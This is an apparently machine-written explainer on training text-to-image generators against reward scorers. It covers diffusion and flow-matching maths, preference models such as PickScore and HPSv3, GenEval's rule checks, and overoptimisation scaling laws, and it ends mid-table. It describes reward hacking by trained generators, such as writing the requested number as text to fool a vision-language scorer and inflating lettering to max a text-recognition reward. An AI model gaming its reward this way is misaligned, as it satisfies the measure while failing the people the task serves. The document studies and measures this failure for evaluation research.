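# Testing Reward-Trained Image Generators with Scorers They Were Not Trained On

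## What it means to train an image generator on a reward

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web, and it learns to produce the kind of picture that goes with a given caption. Users often want something else, because many web images cut objects off at the frame and many captions describe their pictures badly. Models trained on this material have trouble even with simple requests, such as a specific number of objects in a specific colour.

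Many developers add a stage of reward training, in which they choose a scorer and adjust the generator until its images score higher. A scorer is any automatic procedure that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number for quality, preference or correctness. Some scorers are reward models, which are neural networks trained on human judgments of images, such as the commonly used PickScore and ImageReward. Others check for specific features. GenEval, for example, runs an object detector on the image to check for the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. The scorer used in training, or the sum of scorers if there are several, is called the training reward.

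Every scorer makes mistakes, and a generator can raise its score by producing images that the scorer rates too highly. Researchers therefore also grade the images with held-out scorers, which they did not use to train the generator, select images, or choose which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to keep. How much this test can reveal depends on what reward training does to a generator, which depends on how a generator makes an image.

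### From noise to image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. To train a diffusion model, developers take a real image, add random noise of a randomly chosen strength, and have a neural network predict the noise. After enough examples, the network can estimate the noise in any noisy image.

Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler (the procedure that calls the network) draws an array of pure noise, $x_T$. The network takes this array, the step number and an encoding of the prompt, and estimates the noise. The sampler removes a portion of that noise, which gives $x_{T-1}$, and the loop repeats until it reaches $x_0$, the finished image. Fifty steps is a common number. The original sampler also adds a little fresh noise at each step, so that a step is a random draw from a bell curve, as Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023),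 in *DPOK*, write it:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c),\,\Sigma_t\big)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\mu_\theta$ is the centre of the curve (the network's estimate of a slightly cleaner image) and $\Sigma_t$ is its fixed spread. To strengthen the prompt's influence, the sampler usually runs the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. Stable Diffusion, the open model family used in most of the experiments below, does all this in a compressed representation, then uses a decoder to turn the result into pixels.

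Flow-matching models, among them Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, take a simpler path. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe it as a straight line between an image $x_0$ and a noise sample $x_1$:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

The network learns to predict the direction along this line, $x_1-x_0$. Generation starts from noise at $t=1$ and takes small steps against the predicted direction until $t=0$. The usual sampler adds no fresh noise, so the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the image, which complicates some kinds of reward training.

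### Reward minus a charge for drifting

For each prompt, a generator defines a probability distribution over images, and reward training shifts that distribution towards images that score well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, give the usual aim:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_0\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x_0,c)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big]$$

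The generator in training is $\pi_\theta$, and the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same generator before reward training. The training reward $r(x_0,c)$ is the score of image $x_0$ for prompt $c$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the images that the current generator produces for them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over those same images, of the logarithm of the ratio of an image's probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

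The formula has an exact solution, which makes the role of $\beta$ easier to see:

$$\pi^*(x_0\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\,e^{\,r(x_0,c)/\beta}$$

The ideal generator multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward, and $Z(c)$ only rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the base model produces two images equally often and one scores a point higher than the other. With $\beta=1$, the ideal generator produces the higher-scoring image about 2.7 times as often. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so about 22,000 times as often. If the extra point came from an error in the scorer, the generator with $\beta=0.1$ would still choose that image over the other almost every time.

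Fan and colleagues add the penalty because a generator that follows the reward alone may overfit to it and lose the skill of the base model. They cannot compute the divergence for finished images, since that would mean summing over every path from noise to the image. Instead, they prove that it is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, and they penalise that sum. Each step compares two bell curves of equal spread, so its divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. In practice, the penalty measures how far the network's step-by-step predictions have moved from the base model's, whether the change is good or bad.

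No setting of $\beta$ suits every task. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1 to render written text, training collapsed at a value of 6 and was stable at 12, but on GenEval's object-placement prompts 6 did better than 12. They guess that moving objects requires a larger departure from the base model than correcting letters. Researchers also disagree on whether the penalty is necessary. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, left it out, citing earlier evidence that it may do no more than stopping the training early. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty and early stopping are not equivalent for flow-matching models. With a well-tuned penalty, training took longer but reached a similar reward and kept the image quality.

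### Four ways to raise the reward

Policy gradient methods, which come from reinforcement learning, generate images, score them, and make the steps behind the high-scoring ones more probable. Black and colleagues' version, DDPO, treats each denoising step as a decision and gives the reward only at the end, for the finished image. The update follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

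so every step on the way to an image gets credit in proportion to that image's score. The method needs only the number that the scorer returns, which means that anything computable can serve as a reward; Black and colleagues even used the size of the image file after compression. DPOK, developed at the same time, adds the KL penalty. Flow-GRPO extends the approach to flow-matching models, whose fixed path from noise to image leaves no alternative decisions to compare. Liu and colleagues replace the sampler with a random one that has the same distribution of noisy images at every moment. They then draw a group of images for each prompt, subtract the group's average score from each image's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. An image that beats its group becomes more probable, and one that falls short becomes less so.

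Training is faster when the scorer is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how its output changes with each pixel. Training can then pass these gradients back through the image and the denoising steps to adjust the generator's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, report that their method, DRaFT, raised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO's policy gradients. These methods differ in how many steps they go back through. ReFL, which preceded DRaFT, stops generation at a random late step, predicts the clean image directly from there, and goes back through only that prediction. DRaFT goes back through all the steps or only the last few. AlignProp, from Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, picks the number at random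 for each update, because going back through every step each time made the generator produce the same image for every prompt within two passes over the training data. The two groups disagree on what works best. Clark and colleagues got a higher reward from the last step alone than from all fifty, which they attribute to gradients exploding over long chains. Prabhudesai and colleagues got a lower reward from the last step alone than from a random number of steps. Neither method can directly use a scorer such as GenEval's count of detected objects, since a count does not change smoothly with the pixels.

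Learning from preference pairs does without a scorer during training. The data are pairs of images for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language models, starts from the exact solution given above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x_0,c)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x_0\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The last term is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference depends only on the two generators, and training can widen it in favour of the preferred image. As Wang and colleagues describe it, Diffusion-DPO replaces the probabilities, which are hard to compute for a diffusion model, with prediction errors. It adds noise to each image and compares how well the trained generator and the base model predict that noise. The trained generator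 should improve on the base model more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. Either people or a scorer can choose the preferred image. In Wang and colleagues' own DPO runs, an automatic scorer chose it, and a scorer used this way is a training reward, just like one that DDPO uses at every update.

Best-of-N draws N images for a prompt and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest, without changing the generator's weights. Clark and colleagues used N = 16 as a baseline for their trained models. The method is simple, but it multiplies the compute needed for each picture by N and can only select from what the base model already produces. If one image in a hundred has some desired property, a batch of 16 contains at least one such image about 15% of the time. Selection also exploits the scorer's errors, though less than training does, because an image's rank depends on both its quality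 and how much the scorer overrates it. The scorer used for selection therefore cannot serve as a held-out scorer for the result.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or reward overoptimisation, occurs when the training reward rises but whatever it is meant to measure stays flat or gets worse. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define it more narrowly, as a loss on the true objective caused by optimising an imperfect proxy for it. Liu and colleagues also count a loss of variety. By their definition, a generator has hacked its reward if it produces nearly the same attractive picture from every starting noise, even if there is nothing wrong with any single picture.

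Black and colleagues, for example, tried to train a generator to draw the right number of animals. The scorer was LLaVA, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). It described each image, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. The generator began to write the number in the picture. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA reported the written number instead of the number of animals drawn, which raised the reward.

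A plot of the training reward cannot show when this begins, because the reward can rise for both a correct drawing of six turtles and a misspelt caption. Black and colleagues looked through the checkpoints by hand and kept the last one before the images deteriorated.

### New prompts and new scorers

Machine-learning researchers usually check for overfitting with data that the model has not seen. For an image generator, that means held-out prompts, and reward-trained generators tend to do well on them. Black and colleagues trained a generator on the names of 45 animals, with an aesthetic score as the reward. The score also rose on 38 other animals and, to a lesser degree, on 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. But the same scorer was used throughout, so if it overrates a certain glossy style, it will overrate that style on new prompts too.

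Clark and colleagues tested the two kinds of generalisation separately. They scored every generator with HPSv2, a reward model trained on human comparisons, and changed either the training prompts or the training reward.

| Training reward | Training prompts | HPSv2 score on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.2695 |
| HPSv2 | Same collection as the test prompts | 0.3467 |
| HPSv2 | A different collection | 0.3332 |
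| PickScore | Same collection as the test prompts | 0.2875 |

Training on a different collection of prompts kept more than four-fifths of the gain, compared with less than a quarter when training on a different scorer. The gap is large, but the exact fractions mean little because this is only one pair of scorers and the PickScore run may not have changed the generator by the same amount.

A generator's images can score higher on its training reward, even for new prompts, while looking worse to people. Wang and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1 on a reward for legible text, computed by a text-recognition program. On 1,024 test prompts, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.95. They then showed 21 people 20 sets of four images from the same task, with one image in each set from the base model and three from trained versions. They do not say whether these images came from the test prompts. Asked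 about general quality, the viewers chose the base model's image 33.1% of the time and the image from the 0.95 version 8.1% of the time. The lettering had become huge and easy for the program to read, and much of the scene around it had disappeared.

The same pattern of scores can accompany a real improvement. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained with HPSv2, and the reward on new prompts rose from 2.86 to 3.32 (they report it on a different scale). People preferred the trained generator's image quality to the base model's in 79.2% of 500 paired comparisons. The scores on new prompts looked like a success in both studies, so human viewers were needed to distinguish the two cases.

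Collecting human ratings at every checkpoint is slow and expensive, so a held-out scorer is a useful, cheaper substitute. In an early test, Black and colleagues trained a generator on four prompts with ImageReward as the reward and tracked its images with a separate aesthetic scorer. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall before training had used 25,000 scored images.

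## What the common scorers measure

The aesthetic scorer in that test takes only the image as input, so its score can reflect that the wolves have begun to look worse, but not whether there are four of them. ImageReward, which supplied the training reward, also takes the prompt. The meaning of a rise or fall in a score depends on the scorer's inputs, how the program turns them into a number, and whose judgments its developers trained it on.

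### Similarity to the prompt, and looks

Many scorers start from CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a vector (a long list of numbers) and the other does the same for a text. Training pushed the vectors of an image and its own caption to point in similar directions. CLIPScore measures how closely the vectors of a generated image $x$ and its prompt $c$ line up:

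$$\text{CLIPScore}(x,c)=\max\big(0,\;\cos(E_{\text{img}}(x),\,E_{\text{txt}}(c))\big)$$

Here $E_{\text{img}}$ and $E_{\text{txt}}$ are the two networks. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The original version multiplies the cosine by 2.5, and *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) multiplies it by 100. Most of that range goes unused. In *GenEval*'s tests, average scores ran from 27.3 for minDALL-E, an early open model, to 36.7 for Stable Diffusion XL.

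CLIPScore is poor at judging how a scene is arranged, probably because it represents the whole prompt with a single vector. Ghosh and colleagues turned it into a pass-or-fail test, using the best cutoff for each kind of prompt, and compared the results with human annotators' judgments. On prompts about the relative position of two objects, the CLIP version that did best overall matched the human judgments on 68% of images, while two annotators agreed with each other on 80%.

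The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small neural network that takes CLIP's image vector and returns a rating, nominally between 1 and 10. The prompt is not part of its input (*ReNO*, 2024), so an attractive picture of a cat gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a train. It was trained on ratings of single images. These come from AVA, a collection of photographs, and Simulacra, a collection of machine-made images, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023). The developers of Stable Diffusion also used the predictor to filter their training data, so some generators were already more likely to produce images it rates highly before any reward training began.

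### From pairs of images to a score

Preference models learn from choices instead of ratings. An annotator looks at two images for the same prompt and picks the better one, and the model has to find scores that explain many thousands of such picks. The usual link between scores and picks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each image a positive strength $s$, and suppose that it wins a comparison in proportion to its share of the total strength:

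$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

A neural network can return negative numbers, so let its score $r$ be the logarithm of the strength, $s=e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training should make the observed picks as probable as possible. The probability of all the picks together is a product over pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

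$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(c,\,x_w,\,x_l)}\log\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big)$$

Here $x_w$ is the image that the annotator picked and $x_l$ is the one that lost.

Suppose a model gives image A a score of 1.2 and image B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$ is 0.69, so the model predicts that 69% of people would pick A. If the annotator picked A, the pair adds $-\log 0.69=0.37$ to the loss. If the annotator picked B, the pair adds $-\log 0.31=1.17$, and the gradient on each score is more than twice as large.

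The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two images for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every wolf picture and subtracting 3 from the score of every castle would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning, and comparing a wolf's score with a castle's has none either. The gap reflects how consistently annotators prefer one image, not how much better it is. If 65% of annotators prefer image A, the best-fitting gap is 0.62, and if 90% prefer it, the gap is 2.20. A small flaw that everybody notices can therefore produce a wider gap than a large difference that annotators disagree about.

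### Four preference models

Three of the models in common use date from 2023. The earliest is *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Staff at a data annotation company ranked between four and nine images for each prompt. The prompts and images came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and the images they received. Rankings for 8,878 prompts gave 136,892 pairs. ImageReward uses BLIP, which combines features of the image and the prompt before a small final network returns the score. CLIP keeps the two separate until it compares their vectors. The team trained ImageReward with the loss above and had to freeze part of the network because the model overfitted quickly.

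On 6,399 test comparisons, ImageReward picked the same image as the annotators 65.1% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (65.3%). Its accuracy also varied with what the prompt specified. When Fan and colleagues checked ImageReward on simpler prompts of their own, its accuracy was 86% for colours, 80% for locations and 74% for counts.

PickScore is a large version of CLIP that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, fine-tuned on choices made by users of a public web app. Users typed a prompt, saw two images and either chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The training set holds 583,747 such choices from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. PickScore's score is the match between the two vectors times a learned multiplier. The loss is the one above, except that a tie has a target of 50% for each image.

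PickScore's accuracy on the team's test set was 70.5%, against 68.0% for human experts, which the team calls superhuman. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the experts were friends and colleagues of the team who did not know what the user had in mind. The test set has only 500 pairs, so the sampling error is about two percentage points. Random guessing scores 56.8% on this test because a tie earns half a point. The team also noticed that PickScore sometimes scores the prettier image above the one that follows the prompt.

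To get more variety than Stable Diffusion and its relatives could offer, Wu and colleagues collected 798,090 choices for HPSv2 on about 434,000 images from nine generators and a set of real photographs. They also had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts without style words, because about 15% of the prompts named one artist, Greg Rutkowski. Like PickScore, HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP model. It was 83.3% accurate on its own test set, and two annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time.

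The higher score does not make HPSv2 18 points better than ImageReward, because many of Wu and colleagues' pairs include one clearly worse image, and people agree more easily on those. Annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, an older generator, but 65% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Even the aesthetic predictor, which does not use the prompt, reached 76.8% on this test set. The team also tuned its training settings for accuracy on the same test set, so 83.3% is probably a little too high.

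*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of the four, replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and trained it on 1.17 million comparisons. The data include images from newer generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, and 57,759 high-quality photographs that the team selected with an aesthetic predictor. For most pairs, 9 to 19 people gave a judgment. HPSv3 also treats each score as uncertain. The network returns the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the predicted preference is the average of $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$ over both images' distributions, so unreliable labels affect training less.

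Changing the network improved accuracy much more than changing the loss. With the same training data, a scorer that started from CLIP reached 63.5% accuracy on the new test set. The large vision-language model reached 76.3% with the ordinary loss and 76.9% with the uncertain one. Size also mattered, since a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached only 66.3%.

### Vision-language models as judges

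A vision-language model can also score images without training on preferences. VQAScore, named after visual question answering, asks the model whether the image shows what the prompt describes. The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer "yes". Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) object in *DynEval* that this can miss small distortions and errors in one part of the scene. Other methods have a language model split the prompt into several questions and check each one against the image. This shows which part of the prompt the image failed to match, but the score then depends on the quality of the questions. Most of these methods also measure little of how the image looks. For example, an image of a six-fingered hand holding a red cup still passes every question about a hand, a cup and the colour red.

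UnifiedReward is a vision-language model fine-tuned on human preferences for both images and video. It can rate one image or compare two. DeQA measures only technical quality and doesn't take the prompt as input, so, like the aesthetic predictor, it can give a high score to a clean image of the wrong thing. It assigns probabilities to five verbal grades, from bad to excellent, and the score is the probability-weighted average grade on a scale from 1 to 5. It was trained on human quality ratings, mostly of photographs with faults such as blur, noise and compression.

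Researchers can also ask a general chatbot such as GPT or Gemini to score images against a written list of criteria, but the answers are noisy. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that general vision-language models can give very different scores to two images of similar quality, and that the scores change from one query to the next. The paper's own model has eight billion parameters and writes a critique before scoring several aspects of the image from 1 to 4, including faithfulness to the prompt and visual quality. An earlier comparison, *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), found that vision-language models were more accurate and stable judges when they answered in words (such as "good" or "poor") than in numbers. In the same comparison, small scorers like PickScore still beat the open vision-language models on prompt alignment and image quality, though not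 on safety and bias.

### Checks that follow rules

GenEval runs a fixed series of checks on images generated from 553 prompts, rather than using a single network to return a quality score. Ghosh and colleagues produced the prompts from templates. Each prompt asks for one object, two objects, a number of objects (two to four), an object in a given colour, two objects in a given position ("a photo of a bench left of a bear"), or two objects in different colours. All the objects belong to the 80 classes of COCO, a collection of labelled photographs.

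1. **Detection.** An object detector called Mask2Former, trained on COCO, searches the image. For each object it returns a class, a box, an outline and a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval keeps the detections above 0.3.
2. **Presence.** The list must contain at least one bench and one bear. A second bear does no harm.
3. **Count.** The bench prompt skips this check. For a prompt that asks for three bears, the number of detections must be exactly three, and the confidence cutoff rises to 0.9, because the detector tends to return too many doubtful boxes when an image holds several objects of one kind.
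4. **Position.** GenEval compares the centres of the two boxes. The bench counts as left of the bear if

$$x_{\text{bear}}>x_{\text{bench}}+0.1\,(w_{\text{bench}}+w_{\text{bear}})$$

where $x$ is the horizontal position of a centre and $w$ the width of a box. For "above" and "below", the rule uses vertical positions and heights.

5. **Colour.** The bench prompt skips this check too. For a red bench, GenEval crops the image to the bench's box and paints everything outside the outline grey. CLIP then compares the result with phrases such as "a photo of a red bench" for ten colours, and the closest colour must be red.
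6. **Verdict.** The image passes if it meets every requirement and fails otherwise.

Suppose the bench's box is 400 pixels wide with its centre at 300, and the bear's box is 300 pixels wide. To count as right of the bench, the bear's centre must lie beyond $300+0.1\times 700=370$. A bear centred at 700 passes, but one sitting on the bench with its centre at 350 fails, although it is slightly to the right. Ghosh and colleagues added this margin because annotators did not regard overlapping objects as left or right of each other.

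Each generator makes four images per prompt. GenEval calculates the fraction of images that pass in each of the six tasks, then averages the six fractions. A generator whose images all pass scores 1, even if the images are ugly.

The GenEval team collected 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images to test the scorer's verdicts. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators gave the same answer, GenEval's agreement rose to 91%. Easy prompts inflate these figures. Nearly every image for a single-object prompt was correct, so GenEval reached 95% agreement on those prompts but did no better than chance on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. GenEval also makes systematic errors. It can merge overlapping objects of the same kind into one detection, holes in an object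 can cause errors in the colour check, and the detector often misreads clip art because it was trained on photographs. GenEval's agreement with people has also fallen as generators have changed since 2023.

Text-recognition checks work in a similar way. The prompt contains some words in quotation marks, a text-recognition program reads whatever letters it finds in the image, and the score falls with the number of mistakes. Liu and colleagues' version is

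$$r=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{d}{n}\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of characters requested and $d$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If a sign should say "BAKERY" and says "BAKRY", one edit out of six gives a score of 0.83. Nothing else in the picture counts, which is how a generator with huge lettering and hardly any scene could reach 0.95.

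### How often scorers agree with people

Ma and colleagues ran the main preference scorers on the test pairs of four datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each scorer gave the higher score to the image people preferred.

| Scorer | ImageReward's test pairs | PickScore's | HPSv2's | HPSv3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
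| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| CLIP (large version) | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |

The last column has the newest generators, and every older scorer is below 66% there. HPSv3 leads that column partly because its training pairs come from the same collection as the column's data.

Scorers do much better at ranking whole generators than at judging single pairs of images. Ma and colleagues compared each scorer's ranking of 11 generators with a human ranking, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and around 0 for an unrelated one. PickScore reached 0.81, HPSv2 0.87 and HPSv3 0.94, but CLIP reached only 0.30. Averaging over many prompts cancels the random errors in single comparisons, so a scorer that is right about two pairs in three can still order generators fairly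 well. Averaging does not cancel consistent errors, such as extra points for strong colours. When Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select images over several rounds of refinement, the results were oversaturated.

Single comparisons look less reliable on newer benchmarks. *RationalRewards* (Wang et al.) tested a range of judges on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and GenAI-Bench, which both contain pairs of images with a recorded human preference.

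| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench 2 (%) | GenAI-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no preference training | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 59.8 | 67.9 |
| RationalRewards (8B) | 64.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 73.1 |

Even the best judge in this April 2026 comparison disagreed with people on about one pair in four. The judges' ranking also depends on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 beats UnifiedReward by six points on one and loses to it by seven on the other, so a single accuracy figure is a weak reason to choose a held-out scorer.

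Another problem is that reward-trained generators may produce images unlike any in a scorer's training data. *HPSv3++* (2026) presents a successor to HPSv3 that tries to address this. Its developers generated six images per prompt with Qwen-Image, a recent generator absent from HPSv3's training data. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for looks. HPSv3 picked the preferred image in about 73% of these pairs for prompt-following and 75% for looks, slightly below the 76.9% on its own test set. A version of HPSv3 built on a newer vision-language model scored slightly higher than HPSv3 on that original test set, at 77.6%, but only about 67% on both new sets of pairs.

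The true drop may be larger. To clean the labels, the developers discarded any pair where HPSv3 and a second automatic judge both disagreed with the annotator, which removed some of HPSv3's mistakes from the test. This filtering may also have inflated the scores of HPSv3++ (88.1% for prompt-following and 79.1% for looks), since its developers built it from HPSv3 and a smaller relative of the second judge.

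The paper also argues, based on the spread of scores, that a scorer gets worse at telling images apart as the generator's reward training goes on. The standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during training, while that of HPSv3++ rose from 1.23 to 2.67. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the images become more alike during reward training, which would narrow the spread even for a perfect scorer. HPSv3++ also has a training term that rewards a wide spread, and it takes the stage of the generator's training as an input. When the developers kept the images fixed and raised only that input, the spread still grew.

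A test with people supports the new scorer more directly. The developers trained Qwen-Image once with each scorer as the reward, and 12 annotators compared the results on 100 prompts. They preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. This suggests that HPSv3++ is the better training reward, but the test does not measure how accurate either scorer is at each stage of training. Accuracy plausibly falls as a generator moves away from the images that a scorer learned from, but the size of the effect is unknown.

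### Why raw differences cannot be compared

The same paper illustrates the problem of scale with an experiment that trained FLUX.1 for 500 steps, using HPSv3 as the reward and four other scorers to track the images.

| Scorer | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.2769 | 0.3293 | +0.0524 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 6.0023 | 6.5077 | +0.5054 |
| CLIPScore | 0.2705 | 0.2629 | −0.0076 |
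| GenEval | 0.8698 | 0.8254 | −0.0444 |

The HPSv2 gain is very large for that scorer, even though it is numerically a tenth of the aesthetic gain. When Wu and colleagues ranked 20 generators with HPSv2 in 2023, average scores on animation prompts ranged from 0.233 to 0.282. Training for 500 steps added about as much as the gap between the worst and best of those generators, though the comparison is rough because the prompts are different.

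Papers sometimes report the same scorer in different units. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an HPSv2 gain from 28.23 to 30.93. These scores are the cosine multiplied by 100, so the gain of 2.70 would be 0.027 in the table above.

The same gap in score can stand for very different preferences on different scorers, so rescaling them all to run from 0 to 1 would not make their scores comparable. If two images have HPSv2 cosines of 0.28 and 0.27 and the multiplier in the loss is 100, the gap becomes 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 73% of people would pick the higher-scoring image. ImageReward has no such multiplier, so if it gives two images 0.28 and 0.27, the prediction is 50.2%.

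Percentage gains are no better, because a preference model's zero point is arbitrary. Xu and colleagues' averages for six generators ranged from −1.24 to 0.26, and Ma and colleagues' averages for eleven ranged from −0.24 to 10.55. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 on ImageReward is a gain of 100%, but adding 10 to every score would make the same rise a gain of about 1% without changing any of the model's predictions.

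GenEval's units are easy to interpret, since a rise of 0.05 means roughly five more passes per hundred images. But the score cannot exceed 1. Qwen-Image started at 0.947 in the same set of experiments, so it could gain at most 0.053, however much its images improved.

Wu and colleagues found that DrawBench, a popular set of 200 varied prompts, was too small for stable HPSv2 averages. The difference between Stable Diffusion 1.4 (27.23) and version 2.0 (27.31) was only 0.08, much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.6 among the averages for different groups of prompts.

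## How training on one reward goes wrong

Averaging over many prompts cancels a scorer's random errors, but reward training undoes this by making high-scoring images more common, including those the scorer overrates. Early in training, most of the gain in score usually comes from real improvements. As training continues, fewer real improvements remain, and overrated images account for a growing share of the gain.

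### A score that rises and then falls

The standard measurements of this pattern come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford human ratings at every stage of training, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on data labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

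The team measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the square root of the KL divergence, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Two formulas fitted the gold score, one for best-of-N selection and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the early rise steeper, and a larger $\beta$ makes the decline start sooner. Both constants can depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-N and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, the whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 2.7 times the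 peak distance.

Best-of-N rarely gets far along its curve because the number of samples limits how much it can change the distribution, whereas training has no such limit. Keeping the best of $N$ samples produces a KL divergence of at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and only 5.9 for a thousand.

The rise and fall is better established than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data. The formulas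 also describe the decline without explaining it, and their constants were fitted to particular language models, so they cannot predict when an image generator will peak.

### Trivial gaps, full-size updates

One explanation concerns the arithmetic of group-based methods such as Flow-GRPO, which favour or discourage an image with score $r_i$ according to its advantage:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

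Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame much of the reward hacking in these methods on the division. Suppose HPSv2 gives nearly equal scores to four images generated for one prompt. For another prompt, the scores are a hundred times as far apart.

| Image | Score, close group | Score, spread group | Advantage in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2801 | 0.25 | −1.18 |
| B | 0.2803 | 0.27 | −0.39 |
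| C | 0.2804 | 0.28 | 0 |
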